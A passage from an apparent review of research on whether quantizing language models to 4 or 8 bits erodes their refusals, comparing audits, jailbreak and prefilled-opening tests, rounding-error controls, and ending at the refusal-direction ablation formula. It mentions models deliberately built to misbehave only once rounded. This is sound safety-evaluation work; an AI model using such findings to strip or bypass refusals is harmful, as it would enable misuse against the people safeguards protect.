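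Studies also disagree about whether random noise is a fair stand-in for rounding error. In Felicio's data, it was a close match. Noise spread evenly over all logits and adjusted to the same KL as real compression reproduced the ratio of flips to total variation with an average error of about 4 percent, and if anything it caused more flips. Razan and Shivam (2026) studied refusals, measuring the margin at the first token of the reply. By Kaya's account of the study, random weight noise predicted fewer flips than real 4-bit error produced, and the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. The two studies matched and counted different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if Razan and Shivam's result holds more widely, a noise model that works for ordinary text will underestimate how many refusals a 4-bit copy loses.

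## What audits of quantized chat models found

An audit sends the same prompts to a model and its quantized copies and compares the replies. Published audits differ most in their results for the most common case, a chat model rounded to 4 bits after training. Where the margin between refusing and answering is small, rounding can change the outcome. It may turn refusals into answers about as often as it turns answers into refusals, or the changes may go mostly one way.

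### The case that 4-bit rounding is nearly neutral

Prasad and Pal tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They repeated each test at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and 0 means greedy decoding. They ran 161 of the 162 combinations and collected about 2,000 replies from each. Six judge models labelled the roughly 322,000 replies.

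For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate nearly doubled, from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Before quantization, this model already had the highest attack success rate of the nine, and so the weakest safety training by that measure. That fits the account of margins in the previous section, because a model that often complies probably makes many of its refusals by only a small margin.

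Prasad and Pal found that temperature affected the stability of decisions more than quantization did. At a temperature of 1, their measure of decision instability reached 53.0 percent in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Sampling flipped individual decisions, but the flips largely cancelled out. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of unstable decisions rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. An auditor who draws one reply per prompt at a high temperature could easily mistake such flips for an effect of quantization.

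Rounding and temperature together mostly did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal computed an index that is positive when the combined damage exceeds that sum, and it ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. They conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression. Other researchers cite the same paper as evidence that compression can harm safety while leaving general ability intact, so it supports the claim that quantization has little effect on safety only when the quantization is moderate. Kharinaev and colleagues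 also cite a 2024 study of Vicuna 13B by Belkhiter and colleagues, in which quantized copies resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original.

### The case that refusals can disappear while quality holds

Kadadekar asks whether a developer who has checked a quantized copy's quality can skip the safety test. The study covers 51 pairs of model and format, including six baselines. Of the 51 pairs, 40 are llama.cpp files, ranging from 16 bits down to about 2.5, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies. The models are two Llamas, two Qwens, a Mistral and Phi-2, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights.

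Each pair received 735 prompts testing quality, such as summaries, questions and coding tasks, and 468 testing safety. The main quality measure is BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to score how closely a reply resembles a reference answer. Kadadekar classes a build as "hidden-danger" if its quality score falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. If the quality score falls between 2 and 5 points, the build is "near-hidden-danger".

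Nine builds were hidden-danger and one was near-hidden-danger. Their refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies. The other four AWQ and GPTQ copies, all made from Qwen models, lost 14 to 48 points of refusal, but their quality also fell, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. With llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, the refusal rate as scored by a judge changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models.

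No quality score worked as a general warning of reduced safety. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation across builds was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three. Each correlation is based on only a few builds, so individual values mean little, but a dependable proxy should at least have kept the same sign across models.

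*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* also reports that quantization consistently degraded safety in English, Korean and Arabic. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested rounding stored intermediate results instead of weights, and found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

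Kadadekar noticed that damaged builds also refused differently. The unquantized Llama-3.2-1B opened most of its refusals with a stock phrase, "I can't assist with". Its GPTQ copy used more varied openings and longer refusals. Kadadekar turned this into a screen called the Refusal Template Stability Index, which combines four features of a build's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
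- the share of openings that are distinct
- how evenly the refusals are spread over the different openings
- their average length in tokens

The index is a weighted sum of the changes in four features from the original model. The size of each change is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the builds in the study, and features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals get more weight. Scores below 0.10 mean low risk, and scores of 0.40 or more mean high risk. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

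The screen put 23 of the 45 quantized builds in the low-risk group, including none of the ten dangerous ones. However, Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 builds. Refitting the screen's weights with one build left out each time gave the same result, but Kadadekar had chosen the features and cut-offs after seeing every build and kept them fixed. Catching all ten is therefore weak evidence that the screen would work on new models. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten. The screen also needs the build's replies to harmful prompts, so it saves only the work of judging them.

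### Where the findings conflict

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Nothing in Prasad and Pal's results contradicts Kadadekar's central claim that a quality score can't replace a safety test. Prasad and Pal tested GPTQ only at 8 bits and did not test llama.cpp formats, so they have no results to compare with Kadadekar's for 4-bit GPTQ and Q4_K_M.

The audits directly conflict on 4-bit AWQ. Prasad and Pal found no increase in attack success in seven of nine AWQ copies, while the refusal rates of all five of Kadadekar's AWQ copies fell by at least 14 points. If each AWQ copy had a two-in-nine chance of becoming less safe, all five would do so about once in 1,800 tries. Chance in the selection of models is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict, and the studies probably differ in some systematic way.

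In an independent check, Kharinaev and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM. QUIK keeps the most influential weights at higher precision, while QuIP# and AQLM encode weights in groups instead of one at a time. The researchers tested the models on 1,067 questions that GPT-4o had rated as likely to be refused and that they had then checked by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge labelled safe.

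| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AWQ was the safest for Mistral but lowered Llama's safety by 3.6 points. Using more bits did not always make a model safer either, since Llama's 2-bit AQLM copy was safer than its 4-bit QuIP# copy. These results come from an early version of the study, which covered 24 settings. According to Kaya, the audit later grew to 66 quantized variants, and still no method was consistently the safest.

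Five linguists also labelled replies from four versions of Llama. They judged 7.4 percent of the original's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8 percent for the 4-bit QUIK copy and 37.0 percent for a copy whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. The human labels therefore confirm that at least one 4-bit build stayed close to its original in safety.

Llama's AWQ copy lost only 0.6 points on an easier set of questions, compared with 3.6 on the harder set. An audit that uses only blatantly harmful requests may therefore miss damage, because most of the model's refusals have wide margins.

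Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested AWQ and a plain 4-bit format on two Qwen3 models, using requests from SORRY-Bench. The 4-billion-weight model fulfilled 44 of 300 harmful requests in bf16, 33 with AWQ and 57 with plain 4-bit rounding. If one treats the replies as independent samples, neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce. Still, the number fell with one format and rose with the other, so a study that tested only one of them would have described 4-bit rounding differently.

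| Study | AWQ copies of | Outcome measured | Change under 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Pal | nine models | attack success, six judges | same or lower in seven |
| Kadadekar | five models, 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights | refusals, counted by keyword | down 14 to 62 points in all five |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | safe replies, one judge | down 3.6 and 1.7 points |
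| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B | fulfilled requests, one judge | down 3.7 and up 3.6 points |

Kadadekar's losses stand well apart from the rest. Several features of that study could account for the gap.

### Keywords and judges

Kadadekar's headline losses come from counting phrases. The data belong to a research project called Banterhearts, and Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) explains that the counter recognises refusals with about 15 patterns. A model that starts to refuse in other words will appear to refuse less. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) gives the judge's results next to the keyword counts. For eight of the ten builds in Kadadekar's two danger categories, the changes in percentage points are:

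| Build | BERTScore | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

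All three llama.cpp builds in the table fall below the 10-point limit when measured by the first judge's labels. The five AWQ and GPTQ builds stay above it, though three of them lose far less by this measure than by the keyword counts. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9 percent of them and moved none of the ten builds to another category. The unchanged categories are hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures for the llama.cpp builds, unless the categories depend on the keyword counts. Neither judge's labels were checked against human labels.

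The losses of up to 68 points for AWQ or GPTQ are keyword counts, while the figure of under 3 points for Q4_K_M comes from the judge, so the two are not directly comparable. By keyword count, the Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-3B lost exactly 10 points with BERTScore almost unchanged, which puts it on the boundary of the hidden-danger category, but the judge found that it refused every request. The gap between the formats appears with either measure. By keyword count, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 10 points, compared with up to 68 for AWQ or GPTQ. According to the judge, it changed the rate by under 3 points, compared with up to 56.8 for AWQ.

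Keyword counting can also hide a loss. It classed only 24 percent of the Mistral baseline's replies as refusals, while the judge classed 91 percent as refusals. Banterhearts attributes the judge's largest losses to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The Llama builds lost 37 and 44 points, so the maximum loss of 56.8 points probably belongs to Mistral, whose AWQ copy lost only 15.9 points by keyword counting. If so, the judge found a loss of more than 50 points for AWQ on a 7-billion-weight Mistral, while Kharinaev and colleagues' judge found a loss of 1.7. Keyword counting can't explain that difference, because both figures come from judges.

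The screen measures changes in how refusals are worded, and those changes can also make a keyword counter miss refusals. Some of the correlation between varied openings and lost refusals therefore comes from the counting method, which weakens the evidence for the screen.

### Whether the quality really held

Quality scores rose in the builds with the largest refusal losses. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B, BERTScore rose by more than 8 points. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words a reply shares with the reference, rose by 26 and 27 points, and a coherence score rose by about 18. Rounding discards information, so it seems unlikely that rounding alone could make a model's ordinary answers so much better.

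Banterhearts attributes the rise in quality scores to the model complying with harmful prompts, which produces text that scores higher than short refusals. But the quality scores came from a separate set of prompts about ordinary tasks, so this explanation could work only if the original model had been refusing many of those too. A change in the length or format of the answers seems more likely. If so, these builds had also changed noticeably on harmless tasks, and a check for score changes in either direction would have flagged them.

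According to Banterhearts, the project set its criterion before analysing the AWQ and GPTQ results, requiring BERTScore to stay within 3 points of the baseline in either direction. Kadadekar's published rule limits only how far BERTScore can fall. Under the two-sided criterion, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B and the GPTQ copy of Phi-2 would no longer count as hidden losses. Four of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds would still count, and the largest loss among them would be 23 points instead of 68.

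The most convincing remaining case is the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Its refusal rate fell by 22.7 points by both ways of counting, while its BERTScore fell by 0.8 points. The GPTQ copy is a less clear case because, although its BERTScore did not change, its ROUGE-L score rose by 17.7 points and its coherence by 12.1.

Whether a loss counts as hidden can also depend on which quality test a developer runs. When Agnihotri and colleagues applied plain 4-bit rounding to Qwen3-4B, the model's score for following explicit instructions fell by 1 point, while its success on requests from real users fell by 8.3. A developer who ran only the instruction test would have seen almost no change.

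### Different software for the copy and the original

A more basic problem is that all eleven AWQ and GPTQ comparisons change the software as well as the weights. Kadadekar ran those builds in Transformers, a general software library for language models, but ran the baselines in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp. Banterhearts acknowledges that this may have contributed to the differences. For the two 7-billion-weight models, the baseline was also an 8-bit file instead of the 16-bit original.

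The software that runs a model can affect refusals because it converts the user's request into the text that the model receives. Two programs may use different chat templates or add different system messages, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. Kaya avoided this problem by comparing every llama.cpp build with a bf16 model that also ran in llama.cpp, and by keeping the date that Llama's template inserts into each prompt constant.

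A software difference would explain why ordinary answers changed so much in the same builds that lost the most refusals, and why Q3_K_S, at roughly 3.5 bits per weight, kept far more refusals than AWQ and GPTQ did at about 4. Another possible explanation is that AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently from llama.cpp. Running the 16-bit models on the safety prompts in Transformers would separate the two effects. Kadadekar used the 16-bit models in Transformers to study their internal activity, but doesn't report their refusal rates there. Without that test, the 68-point loss is poor evidence of what rounding does.

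### Small models and broken replies

Many of the worst results came from small models. The largest hidden losses were in the smallest model Kadadekar tested, and the clearest failure in Prasad and Pal's study was in a 3-billion-weight model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Kadadekar's AWQ copies of the two 7-billion-weight models also lost refusals. None of the weight-rounding audits described here shows what happens in models with hundreds of billions of weights.

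Small models are also more likely to stop making sense. In Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that the judge labelled as fulfilled from 56.7 to 77.6 percent. Agnihotri and colleagues also flagged replies in which more than 30 percent of the three-word sequences were repeats. The share of flagged replies rose from 3 to 42 percent, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5 to 9.2 percent.

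The two shares, 77.6 and 42 percent, add up to 119.6 percent, so at least 19.6 percent of replies must have been both flagged as repetitive and labelled as fulfilling the request. That minimum overlap is almost as large as the 20.9-point rise in fulfilled requests. The rise therefore can't be read simply as a loss of refusals, although some repetitive replies may still contain harmful material. In the same model, AWQ produced repetition in only 7.6 percent of replies and a much smaller rise in fulfilled requests.

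Broken replies can also make a model look safe. Kadadekar's judge had to label each reply as either a refusal or compliance. It labelled 97.7 percent of replies from the 2-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B as refusals, compared with only 36.8 percent by keyword counting, and the copy's BERTScore had fallen by 9.6 points. The judge may have labelled some replies as refusals because they were too garbled to look like compliance. Kharinaev and colleagues handled this better by giving their human raters a separate category for gibberish and repetition.

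### Calibration text and failed conversions

AWQ and GPTQ copies also depend on their calibration text. Banterhearts reports that this text contained no safety prompts for either method, so neither calibration directly measured how the model behaves when it refuses. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* tests the safety of several quantization methods with different calibration sets. Neither Kadadekar nor Prasad and Pal varied the calibration text, so it could have contributed to their disagreement, but how much is unknown.

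A conversion can also fail. Kaya made GPTQ copies of two models with the same tool, and the average log-likelihood loss was 0.04 nats per token for Llama-3.2-3B and 9.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. An ordinary likelihood check was enough to reveal the problem, and Kaya excluded the Qwen copy. An audit that kept such a copy would find a drastic change in behaviour caused by the failed conversion, which would be little evidence about 4-bit storage in general.

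### Common ground

The audits largely agree that 8-bit quantization changes safety behavior little. By the judge's labels, refusal changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's 8-bit llama.cpp files of four models. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests fulfilled fell by 1.3 points in 8-bit Qwen3-4B and rose by 3.1 points in 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B. Kaya's 8-bit results, described earlier, also showed little change. In Kadadekar's 5-bit and 6-bit llama.cpp files, the largest change was 2.7 points.

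Q4_K_M also has a good record, though it has been tested on fewer models. Kadadekar tested it on six models. Kaya tested it on two others whose refusal behaviour had shifted under another 4-bit format, and found no shift in either. Kadadekar rejected one of the six builds and declined to give the format blanket approval. But the reason for the rejection was an 11-point rise in Phi-2's score on a truthfulness test, measured on 50 questions.

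The damage becomes obvious at 2 to 3 bits. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, linguists judged 13.5 percent of the replies from the 2-bit QuIP# copy of Llama unsafe, nearly twice the original's share, and the share of gibberish or repetitive replies rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent. Whether refusal rates rise or fall still varies between models. In Kadadekar's keyword counts, the 2-bit llama.cpp copy of Llama-3.2-1B had a refusal rate 57 points lower than the original's, while the 2-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B had one 16 points higher.

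## Whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error matters

The audits' results differ even for copies with the same number of bits. Kaya tested two explanations. The size hypothesis is that any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding changes refusal, in a direction that depends on the model. Under the pattern hypothesis, the result depends on which weights the rounding pushes up and which down.

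If the size of the rounding error matters and its pattern doesn't, a safety test of one 4-bit copy would roughly predict how other 4-bit copies of that model behave; if the pattern matters, every copy needs its own test. An experimenter can test this by changing the weights as much as rounding does, but in a different pattern, and checking whether refusals change in the same way.

### Earlier comparisons with random noise

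In *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for general ability. They added artificial noise to the weights and activations of four models and matched its overall size, matrix by matrix, to the error from 8-bit rounding. On a word-prediction test, noise and rounding did similar damage to two BLOOM models, but noise did much more damage to two LLaMA models. The shape of the noise (a bell curve, a flat distribution, or a fixed size with random signs) made little difference, but the models lost least when larger numbers got more noise and almost stopped working when smaller numbers got more.

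*Bits or permutations?* reports a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions. Rounding to 4 bits lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.4 to 61.8 percent, while random noise of equal power lowered it to 50.0 percent. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, two random draws of noise gave accuracies of 38.6 and 33.4 percent, and rounding gave 35.1 percent. A single draw therefore doesn't reliably show how much an error of that size affects accuracy.

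Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured safety directly. Storing Llama-3-8B's weights in 4 bits raised its attack success rate on the HarmBench test from 10.7 to 21.0 percent. Gaussian noise raised the rate only to between 14.7 and 16.7 percent, although it damaged the model's text prediction more. But on two other safety measures, the strongest noise did more harm than rounding. The study also didn't match the size of the noise to the rounding error, so its results don't show whether the size or the pattern of the error matters.

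### Comparing the same prompts, with an 8-bit copy as the null

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build used round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but in dated entries in a private repository instead of a public registry.

Every comparison was paired, with the original and the copy answering the same prompts. The McNemar test uses only the prompts on which their labels differ. If the copy is no more or less compliant overall, about as many of those prompts should switch to compliance as switch away from it. A large imbalance is evidence of a net shift in compliance.

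Kaya used the 8-bit copies as the control. They changed the judge's label on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, with no significant net shift. The 4-bit copies changed 18.0, 18.5 and 8.0 percent of labels, but random sampling can produce similar differences without quantization. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B disagreed on 15.1 percent of prompts, and two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9 percent. Kaya therefore reported each 4-bit result as a net shift and compared it with the 8-bit one.

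Gains and losses also nearly cancel in larger models. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the Q4_K_M copy of Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks from fixed options, did worse than the original on 436 of 31,275 questions but better on almost as many, for a net loss of six.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

In one test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. The judge rated 18.0 percent of the original Qwen2.5-3B's continuations harmful, compared with 24.2 percent of the 4-bit copy's. Only the copy's reply was harmful on 68 requests, and only the original's on 33, a split that would be very unlikely by chance. Llama and Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in this test.

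Based on the human labels, the rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given the two replies different labels. Only the copy's reply was harmful in 34 of these pairs, and only the original's in 9, which accounts for about 4.4 points of the rise. The interval is wide because the other 15 points come from just 50 sampled pairs on which the judge had given both replies the same label. Each sampled pair that the judge had labelled harmless on both sides stood for about 16 prompts, so changing one label could move the estimate by almost 3 points. The human labels are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

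In the other test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0 percent of the requests in 16 bits but only 34.8 percent in 4 bits. There were 54 prompts that only the 16-bit version complied with, and 13 that only the 4-bit version did. The 8-bit version's rate was 1.3 points below the 16-bit version's, a difference small enough to be chance. Kaya had first noticed Llama's drop on 200 other prompts and used the 400 new ones to confirm it. Qwen3-4B had seemed to become 10.0 points more compliant on the first set, but its rise on the new prompts was only 3.8 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

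Llama's copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5 percent for the original. Its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests barely changed. This suggests that the copy had become more likely to refuse requests because of their style, not simply better at recognising harm, though the jailbreak-style comparison was exploratory and used only 210 prompts.

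Llama's shift also depended on how the reply began. When Kaya supplied a short compliant opening on the same 400 prompts, the drop shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The shift in Qwen2.5-3B was detectable only with supplied openings, so an audit would have needed to test both ordinary replies and supplied openings to find both shifts.

### Replacing the rounding error with other errors

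For each of these two cases, Kaya computed the rounding error E and added altered versions of it to the original weights. The reversed version, −E, moves each weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. The shuffled versions reassign the 64 error values in each group to different weights within that group. The Gaussian versions replace the errors with Gaussian noise of the same overall size in each row of a matrix. The half-size and double-size versions rescale the error without changing its pattern.

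Kaya also added the unaltered error E to the 16-bit weights. The resulting model reproduced both shifts (+4.8 points in Qwen and −10.7 in Llama), so the software that runs 4-bit weights did not cause them. The table shows the change in the share of harmful or fulfilled requests, in percentage points.

| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
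| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The reversed, shuffled and Gaussian errors did not all move a model in the same direction as the real error, which they should have done if only size mattered. The six random draws averaged +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, and neither average differs clearly from zero. Weak controls don't explain the lack of an effect, since the random errors in Llama reduced likelihood more than the real error did.

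One random draw of noise made Llama 6.5 points more compliant and another made it 7.3 points less compliant, and both intervals exclude zero. Random noise can therefore shift compliance in either direction by the amounts that audits report. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes a similar spread for social bias after quantization, with changes centred on zero and increases about as common as decreases.

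### How well a first-order account fits

Under the first-order account derived earlier, the shift in the refusal rate should be proportional to the error and change sign with it. The results are fairly close to this prediction. Halving the error produced 44 percent of the full shift in Qwen and 56 percent in Llama, and doubling it produced about 1.7 times the full shift in both. Some flattening makes sense because fewer prompts remain near the boundary as the error grows.

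In Llama, the half-size error reduced log-likelihood by 0.005 nats per token, which an ordinary perplexity test would probably miss. The full error reduced it by 0.038 nats. Halving the error therefore left 56 percent of the behavioural shift but only about 13 percent of the likelihood loss. In Qwen, it left 23 percent of the likelihood loss, close to the quarter that the square law predicts.

The reversed errors fit the first-order account less well. They shifted both models in the opposite direction from the real errors, but by only about half the predicted amount for Qwen and about a third for Llama. Neither shift is clearly different from zero, although each is clearly different from the shift the real errors caused.

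In Llama, the real and reversed shifts average −3.3 points, which is the part of the shift that keeps its sign when the error is reversed. Llama may tend to refuse more under any disturbance, which would support a weak form of the size hypothesis. The Gaussian builds are evidence against this, because they became 2.5 points more compliant on average, but the shuffled builds are evidence for it, because they shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift.

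Shuffling within a group preserves more of the rounding error than Gaussian noise does, because it keeps each group's average error and leaves large errors in the groups that had them. Either feature could have caused part of Llama's shift. If so, the relevant pattern would be partly in how the error varies between groups, not only in how it varies between individual weights. Kaya's controls can't distinguish this explanation from chance differences between the three draws of each kind.

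### Whether real rounding errors are special

Kaya classifies both shifts as "rounding-specific". The experiment gives good evidence that the direction of the shifts depends on the pattern of the error, but weaker evidence that real rounding errors change refusals more than random errors of the same size.

If the real error were just another random draw, it would have the largest effect of the seven about one time in seven. It had the largest effect in both models, which would happen about 2 percent of the time if the two cases were independent. But Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the 4-bit copy had already shown a shift, so the real errors were likely to rank high anyway. The published interval for the difference between the real and random errors in Llama, −12.3 to −5.9 points, reflects uncertainty about the prompts but not about which six random errors happened to be drawn.

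The pattern of the rounding error could matter even if each quantizer's error is arbitrary as far as refusal is concerned. Some quantized copies would then refuse more often, some less, and many about as often as before. Researchers have deliberately built models that behave well at full precision and badly once rounded, but the shifts Kaya reported appeared in ordinary public models.

### Other quantizers at similar sizes

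Other 4-bit methods produce real rounding errors with different patterns. Kaya tested several of them on the same two cases.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed conversion | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Bits per weight do not predict the results. In Qwen, round-to-nearest with groups of 32 uses 5.00 bits, the same as Q4_K_M, but made the model 4.1 points more likely to continue into harmful content. Of these working formats, MXFP4 lost the most likelihood in both models, yet it hardly changed Qwen's behaviour and shifted Llama's more than the others did. Q4_K_M changed 15.8 percent of Qwen's labels and 11.5 percent of Llama's, with no clear net direction in either model.

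Some results in the table also don't easily fit the pattern hypothesis. Kaya measured how closely each method's error resembled the round-to-nearest error, from 0 for an unrelated pattern to 1 for an identical one. In Llama, MXFP4 scored only 0.07, but both MXFP4 and round-to-nearest made the model refuse much more. In Qwen, AWQ scored 0.04 and still produced nearly the same shift as round-to-nearest, although AWQ isn't directly comparable because it rescales the weights. Two unrelated errors will push refusals the same way half the time by chance, so a few agreements prove little. But the errors may still share a tendency that six random draws were too few to reveal.

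The size of the error still appears to determine how many decisions change. Felicio measured how far compression moved the gap between a model's two most likely tokens for a given divergence, and found that every type of compression moved it between 0.915 and 1.005 times as far as Gaussian noise did. Chang and colleagues found that different quantizers tend to make large errors on the same texts. This fits Kaya's results if some prompts are sensitive to almost any disturbance, and the pattern of the error determines which way the answers to them change.

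### The same controls on a different behaviour

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, applied similar controls to the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from another copy told to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned the animal. The trained models then named the panda as their favourite animal about 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for models trained on neutral sequences. Masud and Shefa measured the strength of the preference as the gap between these two rates.

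Two 4-bit methods changed that strength in opposite directions, although their errors differed in size by only about 4 percent. HQQ, which needs no sample text, raised it to about 1.3 times its 16-bit value, while NF4 cut it to about 0.3 times. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups of 64 gave anything from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original strength. One shuffle gave the largest value in both of two separately trained models, and another gave the smallest in both, so neither extreme was an accident of a single training run.

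This strongly supports the pattern hypothesis in a model more than twice the size of Kaya's. However, refusal may be more stable than this preference, because developers train it on explicit examples. When Masud and Shefa instead trained models on text that openly praised pandas, HQQ and NF4 changed the preference much less, and its strength stayed between 0.64 and 1.19 times the original when they altered the rounding errors. These models also had smaller weight changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explicit text or the smaller changes made the preference more stable.

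### What a decisive experiment would need

Kaya ran everything on one Apple M2 Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain the choice of models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya was the only human labeler and labeled only the test with supplied openings, so Llama's shift and all the altered-error results depend on judge models. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family. A second judge, Llama Guard, also found a drop for Llama, of 7.2 points.

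A test on larger models should include several sizes, such as 8, 30 and 70 billion weights, and the researchers should choose the models before seeing how any 4-bit copy behaves. Each model would need at least 20 random errors matched in size to the real one, half shuffled and half Gaussian, along with a reversed version of each. With 20 draws, if the real error were no different from a random one, it would have the largest effect about one time in 21. The researchers should test several real quantizers this way so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual build.

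Using more prompts would also measure the shift more precisely. In Llama's test, 67 of 400 labels changed, which gives the measured shift a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 2,000 prompts and the same rate of changed labels, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points. Larger models probably have fewer refusals near the boundary, so their shifts may be too small to detect with only 400 prompts.

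All builds should run in the same software, with an 8-bit copy and a restarted copy of the original as null controls. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that restarting an NVFP4 model alone changed up to 0.92 percent of its decisions, so these controls are necessary.

If the random errors and their reversed versions mostly shift a model's refusal behavior in the same direction as real rounding, the size hypothesis is right for that model. If the effects of random errors instead scatter around zero, and reversing an error reverses its effect, the direction of the shift depends on the error's pattern. If the effects of real quantizers consistently fall outside the range produced by random errors, that would show that refusal is especially sensitive to some structure in rounding error.

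## Where refusal sits in the network and whether rounding damages it more

Rounding might damage refusal more than grammar or arithmetic if refusal depends on an unusually small part of the network. This is plausible because studies of full-precision models found that a few directions in the activations seem to control whether a model refuses, and that the outcome usually depends on the first few tokens of the reply. A small rounding error that changes either could therefore undo a refusal without affecting the model's other abilities.

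### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a vector of several thousand numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, r, is the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along it:

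x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

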